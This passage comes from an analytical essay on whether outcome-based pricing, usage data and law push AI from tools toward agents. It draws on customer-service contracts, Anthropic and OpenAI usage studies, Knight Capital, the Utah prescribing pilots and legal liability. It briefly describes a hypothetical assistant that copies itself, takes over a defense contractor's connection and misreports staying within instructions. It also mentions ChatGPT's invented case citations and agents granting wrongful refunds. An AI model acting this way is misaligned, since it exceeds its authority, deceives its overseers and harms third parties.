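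The seller's best choice of effort is e = b/c, so a larger share makes it work harder. The combined gain to buyer and seller is then

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

which is largest when

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

If luck plays no part, b is 1 and the seller should bear the whole result. If rcσ² is 4, the fee should include only a fifth of the result, and the fixed sum should cover the rest. In the model, the buyer is indifferent to risk, which is more realistic for a large company than for a person with one lawsuit.

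Charging for outcomes is easy in customer service because the seller can spread its risk over many conversations. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations and has a 70 percent chance of earning $0.99 from each. It earns $6,930 on average, with a standard deviation of about $45, or less than 1 percent. Suppose instead that a law firm has three disputes, each with a 70 percent chance of winning $100,000, and keeps a third of whatever it wins. It earns $70,000 on average, but with a standard deviation of about $26,000 and a 2.7 percent chance of earning nothing. These figures assume that the results are independent. If a faulty product brings in thousands of questions that the agent can't answer, spreading the risk over more conversations helps much less.

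The seller's costs are uncertain as well. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom set Fin's price at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, an expected loss of 22 cents each at first. Intercom could afford this because costs later fell, but a small company might not have lasted until then.

Buyers also face a risk, because they can't predict how many outcomes they will pay for. A shop that sends out a batch of broken chairs will get more complaints, so its bill will rise in the same month that it is paying for refunds. A fee per seat would stay the same, and for a finance director with a fixed budget, that can matter more than whether the price depends on results.

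Paying by result can also serve as a guarantee. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's staff recall that in early 2023 users hesitated to pay for something that might not work. A promise to charge only for successes made the product easier to try. A buyer who has used an agent for two years knows how often it succeeds and needs the guarantee less. So demand for these contracts could fall as agents become more reliable, even though demand for the agents would probably rise.

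### Lawyers and doctors

Clients and patients have dealt with the same problem for much longer. American personal injury lawyers usually charge a contingency fee, which is often about a third of what the client recovers and nothing if the case fails. Companies more often pay their lawyers by the hour.

Suppose a client has a 70 percent chance of winning $100,000 at trial and otherwise gets nothing. The other side offers $60,000 to settle, and a trial would take the lawyer another 100 hours. A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee gets $20,000 from the settlement and $23,333 on average from a trial. That is only $33 for each extra hour, so the lawyer has a reason to recommend settling, even though a trial would leave the client about $6,700 better off on average. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour has the opposite incentive. A trial would raise the client's average recovery by $10,000 but add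 $30,000 in fees, which the lawyer would earn whatever the verdict.

Neither fee makes the lawyer want exactly what the client wants. Contingency fees are common where the result is a sum of money and the client can't afford to pay for a lost case. A company that wants a contract drafted has no such sum to share, because the outcome it wants is ten years without a lawsuit over the contract.

Doctors are mostly paid for treatment, through a fee for each service or a salary. A cure depends partly on the patient's age and on whether they take their tablets, and it may take years to confirm. A doctor paid only for cures would also have a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Some fertility clinics do offer refunds to patients who don't have a baby. A birth is easy to verify, and the clinics commonly limit the offer to patients with a good chance of success.

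Even if the 7 percent figure is accurate, it is very weak evidence of whether companies want outcomes from AI. Patients want to get well even though they pay doctors for treatment. We should expect weak demand for outcome contracts when outcomes are slow, uncertain or hard to attribute, however much buyers want those outcomes. For the same reason, the popularity of a contract that charges when nobody replies to an answer would be poor evidence for the first link of the commercial argument, that buyers want outcomes.

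### Why payment by result favours more power to act

These contracts matter more for the third link, about what sellers build. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop: 500 need only an answer, 300 need a change to an order, and 200 need a person. At $0.99 per resolution, an agent that can only answer questions earns its seller $495, because the other 500 customers will ask for a person. If the shop also lets the agent change orders, the seller earns $792. A seller that charges per conversation would earn the same in both cases, at least until the shop renewed its contract.

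Salesforce introduced its charge per resolution together with an agent that it says "acts instead of just answering." The agent can manage cases from the start, and buyers can add order changes and appointments. Sierra went further in July 2026 when it launched Horizon, whose agents call people and send follow-up texts over weeks or months to refinance loans or sell insurance, according to Sacra, a research firm. It's hard to know how much of this is due to pricing. Salesforce's agents could already take actions when it charged by the conversation, and Sierra still charges for volume in some contracts. A better test would be to compare the permissions that similar buyers give their agents under different contracts.

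Two of the newest changes weaken the incentive. Since March, Intercom has earned as much from a planned handoff as from a resolution, so it no longer loses its fee when a buyer wants an employee to finish the case. Zendesk Unlimited goes further, because Zendesk earns the same $0.99 if the buyer's employee solves the whole problem, and might save some computing costs. The buyer still has a reason to automate the work, because it pays the employee's wages, but the seller's price no longer adds to that reason. Lawyers on contingency fees are also paid by result without full control, since American professional rules let the client decide whether to settle.

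A seller that earns more from autonomous work may want more autonomy than is good for the buyer. Suppose that letting an agent issue refunds saves a shop $5 in labour per conversation, and the seller charges $0.99 for each one. The shop gains only if wrong refunds cost it less than $4.01 per conversation on average, but the seller collects its $0.99 however much they cost. Wrong refunds may also be hard to notice, because customers who receive money they weren't entitled to are unlikely to complain or ask for a person. An agent that gives refunds too freely will therefore look very good at resolving conversations. The shop can cap the refunds that the agent may issue alone, or ask the seller to share the cost of the wrong ones.

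## What people use AI for

A seller that earns more from agents may launch them even if few customers have asked for them. Records of use are better evidence of demand than product launches, because many people now have both a chatbot and an agent and choose which to open. But the companies that publish these records mostly measure delegation, where a person hands over a whole task instead of working through it with the system. Delegation includes tasks where the system only produces text, such as a translation.

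### Two forecasts

In 2022 Grace sketched what we might see if the pressure toward goal-directed AI turned out to be weak, without giving the scenario a date or probability. In it, most demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, the text and image generators of the time, which don't try to bring anything about in the world. Companies that want to build such systems can easily do so, and worries about ethics and safety may have reduced the desire for other kinds. A few systems are at least as agentic as people, but they make up a small part of the economy.

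In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted in April 2023, West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky's forecast of tools or Gwern's forecast of agents had held up better. JP Addison replied that both were "fairly wrong," because single systems had become useful for far more things than the tool camp expected but were also "extremely non-agentic." A reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong thought that Gwern was winning, because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as possible for the economic value.

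Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told West he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, in April 2028, and without a coordinated slowdown to explain it, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take a long series of actions without people or learn as they went. His prediction can no longer fail on those terms, because Claude models can already work for hours on their own, according to the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a series of usage studies by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

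Grace's scenario could still come true if developers built very capable agents that few people used, because it concerns what most customers want, whereas Kokotajlo's test concerns what developers can build.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

For most editions of the Index, Anthropic has sampled about a million conversations with Claude. A Claude model labels each one, so the researchers see totals without reading what people wrote. One label describes how the user and the AI divide the work. It has five main values, which Anthropic combines into two groups.

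| Pattern | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task, and the user gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
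| Validation | The user asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

Whether a use counts as automation or augmentation does not depend on what the AI's work changes. "Translate this document" counts as automation, although a Tool AI can do it. If a user spends an hour refining a sales campaign with Claude and then lets it send the emails, that would probably count as augmentation, even though Claude sends the emails itself.

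Many businesses use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77 percent of API records showed automation and only 12 percent showed augmentation. The two were almost even on Claude.ai, the chat service. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that augmentation was ahead again in chat by November 2025, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a sharp fall in API automation in February.

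| Data from | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | No figure |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | Little changed | Slightly higher | Much lower |

The chat figures move by only a few points, and the labelling method can move them by as much. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with an older Claude model, automation came out at 45 percent instead of 49, though they still found that directive requests had risen significantly. The gap between the two models is as large as the fall from August to November, and as large as the whole rise from January to November. Anthropic also changed the labelling model again between the August and November editions. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still toward automation, which may be right,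 but the chat series alone is weak evidence for it.

Users' chats can become less automated even when they delegate as much as before, or more. Suppose a programmer brings 20 jobs a week to the chat service, delegating ten and working through the other ten with Claude. If six of the delegated jobs move to a separate coding agent, only four of the remaining 14 chats are automated. The automated share falls from 50 percent to 29 percent, though the programmer delegates as much as before. Something like this was happening by February 2026, when Anthropic saw coding move from chat to the API.

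People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand it a task outright, and more likely to work on the task with it. Anthropic had previously guessed that sophisticated users would automate more. Experienced users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model and country. These users may have learned that working with Claude gives better results, or they may have moved the jobs they delegate to another product.

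The 77 percent figure for businesses gives little indication of how much Claude did on its own, so it supports the commercial argument less strongly than it appears to. Each API record is a single request and reply, because nothing links a request to earlier ones. As Appel and colleagues point out, the reply often goes straight to a customer or into another program. If a shop's website passes a question about shoe sizes to Claude and displays the answer, the record may well count as automation even though the customer receives only information.

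API tasks were also smaller than chat tasks. Claude estimated that in November 2025 the average API task would have taken a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours for the average chat task. Anthropic also measured autonomy, meaning how many decisions a user leaves to the AI, and found it slightly higher in chat. Translating a paragraph into French, for example, is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. Businesses were therefore delegating many small, well-specified tasks, and their own software determined what happened to each result.

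The sharp fall in February is just as hard to interpret. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests. If a programmer asks it to repair a login page and it sends 40 requests, the sample may include any of them, and most will look like one step in a longer exchange. This could make delegated work look like collaboration, so the fall doesn't show that businesses took work back from Claude.

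In the same data, Anthropic found that the shares of two kinds of API work had at least doubled in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching prospects and drafting emails to them. The other was "automated trading and market operations," which included watching positions, proposing investments and telling traders about market conditions. Much of this trading work is advice to traders, who evidently still make some decisions slowly enough for it to be useful, although trading is the commercial argument's usual example of a job where advice comes too late.

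### What people take away from a session

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced. The sample covers ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, but excludes Claude Code. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 percent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Overall, about a third of conversations produced conversational outputs such as explanations, about a third produced written deliverables such as presentations, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work.

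What the conversations produced depended heavily on whether they were for work or personal use. At work, 20 percent produced a document or report and 9 percent an explanation. In personal conversations, 25 percent produced an explanation, 22 percent a recommendation and only 6 percent a document. This fits the claim that buyers want outcomes fairly well, since workers more often want a finished product than an explanation. It gives much less support to the claim that this demand turns tools into agents, since a Tool AI can supply both reports and recommendations.

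The largest contrast in the June edition is between products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt, although the underlying requests were similar. Claude Code users handed over nearly all the writing. In both cases the result is still a deliverable, and a person decides whether to publish it unless the user has also given the agent access to the website.

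Anthropic rates the autonomy of each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work, and one-third from the different mix of work. Claude Code sessions also used Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet.

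The product seems to affect how much people delegate, so it is hard to infer what they want from what they do. A chat window prompts the user to reply after every answer, whereas a coding agent may work for an hour before returning. If everyone who now chats had a well-designed agent instead, they might delegate much more. But people also choose their product. Someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may already prefer to delegate, or may have set up a program that produces posts in bulk. To separate these explanations, a company would have to offer chat to some users and the agent to others at random.

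The autonomy scale measures how much the AI has to decide, not its power to act. Designing a website scores high because Claude has to choose among many possibilities, but the owner can look at the design before putting it online. A system that phones late borrowers and reads from a script makes few choices but acts on people directly. A system's score on this scale therefore doesn't establish whether it is an Agent AI or a tool.

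Anthropic also found that people stay more involved in work from higher-paid occupations. It matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the best-paid group, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. We would expect this if people weigh the labour they save against the harm a mistake could do, though tasks in higher-paid occupations may also be longer and so need more turns.

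### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

OpenAI instead sorts ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting either. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49 percent of messages were asking in 2025 and that this share was growing. OpenAI concluded that people valued ChatGPT most as an adviser.

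OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do something in messages about work as in other messages. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. This is good evidence that workers want finished outputs. The title suggests that the balance has since changed, but the paper's main figure compares work and non-work messages instead of two dates, and that difference could have existed all along.

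The overall share of doing could fall even if everyone's habits stayed the same. Suppose 60 percent of work messages and 25 percent of other messages are doing. If work messages drop from half of the total to 30 percent, the share of doing drops from 42.5 to 35.5 percent. Work messages on consumer accounts did fall steadily as a share of the total from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Some workers may have moved to employer-paid accounts. The consumer data exclude those accounts and all use of OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate how much work people delegate.

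"Doing" is a broad category that includes editing, coding and analysis. It would cover both a request to rewrite a letter and a request to send one, although the user of a chatbot usually receives the result and decides what to do with it.

### A few users who generate most of the text

Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, for other office work. It can inspect files, run commands and change documents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and university researchers, found that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. The study compared Codex with ChatGPT by counting active users and tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

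| Group | Share of active users who used Codex within 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The user counts resemble Grace's scenario, while the token counts for organisations suggest that agents dominate. Both can be accurate because Codex users generate so much text. If nearly everyone in the sample also uses ChatGPT, the figures imply that the average individual Codex user produces at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user does with ChatGPT. In organisations, the ratio is about ten.

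Token counts are a poor measure of how often people want something, because agents use many tokens on intermediate steps. In Anthropic's data, a work conversation that builds an app uses more than 15 times as many tokens as one that produces an explanation. If users asked for 15 explanations for every app, apps would account for at least half the tokens but only 6 percent of the requests. User counts have the opposite problem, because they give the same weight to someone who checks a football score and someone who hands over a month's work. Spending would be a better measure of what buyers value, but these studies don't divide it between chatbots and agents.

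A small group of heavy users may matter more to a seller than a large group of light ones, especially if the seller charges by the token. That supports the third link of the argument, because developers have reason to build agents even if most people never open one. It doesn't support the stronger claim that tools will disappear. Usage within companies is split the same way. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex generated 88.3 percent of all tokens used by engineers outside OpenAI, but 26.8 percent of the average engineer's tokens. Among legal staff, Codex generated 17.6 percent of all tokens and 1.9 percent of the average person's.

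Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that the share of organisations' active users who used Codex was just above zero in August 2025. It reached 17 percent in under a year, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers.

The jobs have probably grown as well. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of active individual users sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. These figures are a model's estimates from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. The measure also depends on each user's largest request, so people who send more requests are more likely to qualify. But a higher number of requests could explain the whole increase only if users sent roughly 14 times as many.

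Johnston and colleagues describe most of this use as delegated production, because people ask Codex to carry out work instead of only advising on it. This work is closer to acting than drafting a report is, since Codex may change a company's files, configure its software and run its tests. Most of it is also programming, which they note is comparatively easy to verify. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files after a mistake. This keeps the possible loss small, which gives agents an advantage they wouldn't have in surgery or litigation.

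The uses of the two products also overlap. In one week of June, 60.3 percent of exchanges with Codex and 21.9 percent of exchanges with ChatGPT used an external tool, such as web search. Many Codex exchanges were therefore just conversation, and ChatGPT may have had more tool-using exchanges in total because it has far more users. Searching the web to answer a question also doesn't make a program an Agent AI.

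The Codex study covers only OpenAI's customers, and all its figures come from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product, as The Next Web pointed out. The Context Window, a podcast that reviewed several companies' usage reports, concluded that people use the three leading chatbots almost identically, and that the larger difference is between chatbots and agents. If so, the pattern in chat may be fairly general. But customers who pay for a coding agent probably differ from those who have never tried one, and none of these studies includes people who don't use AI.

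### When agents are free and the employer encourages them

OpenAI's staff have no limit on how much AI they can use, they share advice about it, and many understand the models well. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the staff's behaviour may show how people will use agents once adopting them is easy.

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work with Codex. By early April, Codex generated about 20 percent of their output tokens, and within another month about 75 percent. The outcomes they wanted from AI can hardly have changed that much in a month. But Codex was improving, and the company was running training sessions and encouraging every department to use it. So the January figures would have been a poor guide to what these workers would choose once they had a suitable agent and knew how to use it.

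The 17 percent at other organisations may not be a good measure of demand, because many employees there may lack permission to connect an agent to company files or may never have seen one work. The 99.8 percent at OpenAI isn't a measure of ordinary demand either. Its staff don't pay for Codex, so their use of it doesn't show that they find it worth its price. They also work for the company that sells it, and colleagues may expect them to use it.

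Even with easy access, people use agents very differently. At some point during one week of June, 28.6 percent of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at once. About two-thirds of users elsewhere never ran two at the same time. Across OpenAI's business customers, the top tenth of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, according to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*. Someone who supervises several agents can't inspect each step as closely as someone who works with one, so approval is most likely to become a formality when people run several at once.

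### Personal agents

Most delegated office work ends with a file that a person can inspect. Personal agents are a closer test of the argument, because they can send messages and spend money. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI launched agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026, and on December 2 opened them to people paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse, send email and buy things through accounts that its user connects, and it can start without being asked. The wider release shows that OpenAI expects ordinary subscribers to want Dots, but it is too recent to show whether they will keep using them.

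CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half, a figure chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave in October. That is roughly 3 percent of the two countries' population, which is a lot for such a new product, but a company with Meta's audience can reach that number through heavy promotion.

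People can set up an account without letting Muse buy anything. The 10 million would include both an owner who lets Muse renew insurance and answer email and one who asks it for a recipe and never returns. Better evidence would be the number of people who still use Muse after three months, the share of its emails and purchases that nobody approves individually, and how much money people let it spend. If most owners connect a calendar but not a bank card, they want Muse to handle some errands itself and only give advice on others.

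### What users hope to hand over

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, because they can wish for things that no company sells yet. Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of how they used Claude. In the last question, Anthropic invited them to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years. More than half hoped for work with AI that felt meaningful, careers that still mattered, or new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their work, so some respondents must have wanted both.

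These answers suggest that whether people want to delegate a task depends on how they feel about it as well as on how well AI can do it. An accountant might happily hand over matching receipts but want to keep the conversations with clients. Correspondence chess players keep their months of analysis for a similar reason. The commercial argument is strongest for work that people do only for the result, and much weaker for work they enjoy.

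The survey question was about an ideal economy, though, not particular tasks. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would hand over each of their tasks if an AI could do it equally well. Without that condition, people may refuse because they expect mistakes. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment, context and an understanding of the situation. Those with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. These are mostly beliefs about what AI can do, and they could change quickly if AI improved.

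The respondents aren't typical workers. About 30 percent had computing jobs, compared with 4 percent of American employees, and only 12 percent were women. Women delegated less than men in similar occupations, so a more balanced sample would probably show less delegation. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but people who expect AI to help them may be more willing to try delegating.

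Workers often aren't the buyers. A designer may want to keep sketching ideas and hand over only the invoices, while the company that pays for the AI would save more if the AI did the sketching too. The designer's preference will affect the purchase if taking away the sketching makes the designs worse or causes good designers to leave. Otherwise, the company may give the AI work that its employees would rather keep.

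## Where law and liability keep a person in charge

An employer can't give an AI work that the law reserves for a licensed person, and it may not want to give it other work if it has to pay for the AI's mistakes. Gwern concedes that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The commercial argument usually mentions profits, cures and won cases, and regulation limits agents to a different degree in each. Trading programs already place orders by themselves, an AI in Utah has begun to prescribe acne creams under doctors' review, and a lawyer still signs nearly everything that a company files in court.

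### Trading

Anyone may let a program decide what to buy with their own money, but in the United States only a registered broker-dealer can send orders directly to a stock exchange. The broker is responsible for the orders that pass through its systems, whether a person or a program wrote them. The market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that limit the damage from bad orders, but no rule requires a person to approve each order.

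Knight Capital was the first firm that the SEC punished under the rule. According to the SEC (2013), Knight moved some code in its order-routing software in 2005, which broke a function that the firm didn't intend to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly. On August 1 some customer orders triggered the broken function, which couldn't detect when an order was complete and kept sending more. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software sent over 4 million orders to the market. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

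On average, the software sent about 1,500 orders a second and lost about $10 million a minute. Nobody could have reviewed orders at that rate, but people had chances to stop them. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Orders kept going out while staff looked for the fault. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had a tool for monitoring risk but hadn't connected it to order entry, so nothing cut off the orders when the firm passed its capital limits.

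Several of the controls that the SEC found missing were automatic. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that came in, and another would have blocked new orders once the firm's total exposure reached a preset limit. Staff also need written procedures for emergencies, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The law keeps a person responsible for the trading without requiring that person to approve any of it.

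Knight's penalty was $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. Losses on this scale should make a firm careful. If automation earned a firm $500,000 a day more than trading with human approval, it would need 920 trading days, or more than three and a half years, to recover the losses from one such morning. But a firm can't lose more than it owns, so the risk of loss may not give it enough reason to protect others. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the rule is also meant to protect other market participants and the stability of the financial system.

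Knight's loss is a weak test of Grace's claim that harm lowers demand for strong agency. After the loss, the industry did not go back to programs that only advise, but Knight's router followed fixed instructions and had very little agency.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Practising medicine in Utah ordinarily requires a state licence, but since 2024 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive a rule temporarily for a single company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot began on October 5, 2026.

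A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from pre-approved creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away or refer anyone under 18, pregnant or severely affected. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks.

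| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The software is therefore a Tool AI for its first 100 patients and can then become an Agent AI without changes to its code.

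These samples are small for judging safety. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. That evidence may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be very weak for a drug such as a blood thinner.

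The later sampling could also miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A random 10 percent sample has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. A physician should still catch the mistakes that cause side effects, because a physician reviews all of those cases, but might not catch a prescription for a cream that doesn't work.

Nolla has a strong financial reason to reach the last stage, because at $4.99 a month it can hardly afford to keep having two physicians check every prescription. If each review takes three minutes and a physician costs $120 an hour, two reviews cost $12, more than twice the monthly fee. Reviewing one prescription in ten would cost an average of 60 cents per prescription.

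The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes agreements under which a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a person, unlike the customer-service contracts that pay a seller only when no employee takes over. But Nolla's patients can message a physician at no extra cost, and each exchange takes up the physician's time without bringing in more money. Nolla therefore saves money whenever a patient doesn't need a physician, even if the state rules out a bonus for avoiding physicians.

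A patient harmed by a prescription can still sue for malpractice. Each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even if no physician saw it first. The company must insure against the AI's mistakes or set aside its own money to cover them, and its terms of use may not broadly disclaim liability. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, a physician must again review every prescription.

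An earlier Utah pilot has moved more slowly than its design allowed. In December 2025, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Doctors still had to write the first prescription. About three months later, a clinician was still authorising every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits. In early figures from the State of Utah, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

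In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the program already met the usual standard of care. This answers the board's complaint about the first phase, but the board was also worried about later phases.

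The state has tightened the terms. Doctronic could at first seek to advance after 250 renewals in total, but now it needs 250 within each group of medications. With ten groups, it would need 2,500. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

### Lawsuits

Each American state decides who may practise law, and advising someone on their particular case usually counts as practising it. These rules can therefore stop a Tool AI as well as an agent. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have its AI listen to a traffic court hearing and tell the defendant through an earpiece what to say. The defendant would have done all the talking, but DoNotPay dropped the plan after its founder said bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer." The commission found that DoNotPay had never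 tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer.

People may represent themselves in court and can, in principle, use software to prepare. But corporations generally can't appear in federal court without a lawyer, so a company that wants to win a case there must hire one, however capable its software is.

The lawyer must also sign what they file. Under Rule 11 of the federal courts' civil rules, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the arguments have a basis in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and at first stood by them when the court asked. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. This duty is the same no matter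 how much a lawyer's fee depends on winning.

Courts have since caught many other lawyers citing cases that don't exist. A required signature makes someone responsible for a document, but that person may not have read it carefully. Lawyers will be more tempted to skip the reading once it is the slowest step.

Sellers of legal AI have mostly built products that fit these rules. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, whose legal AI product is called CoCounsel, sell mainly to law firms and companies' legal departments. Their systems search case law, review documents and draft contracts or briefs, sometimes completing many steps without help. The customer receives the work, and a lawyer decides whether to send or file it. We would expect this if the law were holding back agents, but lawyers might want to read a brief before filing it even if no rule required them to.

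English regulators have allowed something closer to an AI agent that collects debts. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system can handle a claim from the first reminder letter to the hearing papers, but the client must approve each step. It is not allowed to suggest case law, where invented citations are a known risk, and the firm's solicitors remain accountable for its work.

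### Who pays when an AI agent causes harm

Courts don't treat an AI as a legal person, so somebody else has to pay when its actions harm people. The company that deployed it is usually the easiest to find. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the case reached a Canadian tribunal in 2024. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had only given information, as a tool does, so choosing a tool over an agent would not have protected Air Canada from liability.

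Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it, so someone whose agent buys the wrong flight may have to pay for it. If an AI system injures someone, a court may ask whether the user or the developer was careless, or whether the product was defective. European Union countries have until December 9, 2026 to implement a directive that makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness.

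The commercial argument depends less on whether the buyer or the seller pays for the damage an agent does than on whether either of them does. Suppose an agent saves its buyer $15 per job but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $20,000 of damage to a stranger, which is an expected $20 of damage per job. If the buyer is liable, or if the seller is liable and raises its price by $20, the agent isn't worth using. If the victims can't prove who was at fault, the agent looks worth using because neither the buyer nor the seller pays for the damage.

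Liability could be difficult to prove. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an assistant improve their slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions. The paper argues that the law must at least be able to trace every action by an AI to a human principal, the person or company it was acting for.

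Tracing an action to a person doesn't settle what that person authorised. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human employee given those instructions would assume many unstated limits, and centuries of agency law deal with employees who exceed them. An employer can watch an employee, pay them for good results and sue them for disloyalty. Kolt argues that these remedies may work badly for AI agents, which work very fast and in large numbers, and make decisions that people often can't interpret.

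Arbel and his co-authors go further and want the law to punish and reward AIs directly. They propose an "A-corp," a company that humans own but AIs run. The company could hold money and computing power, which courts could take away if it caused harm. AIs that needed these resources for their own goals would then have a reason to obey the law.

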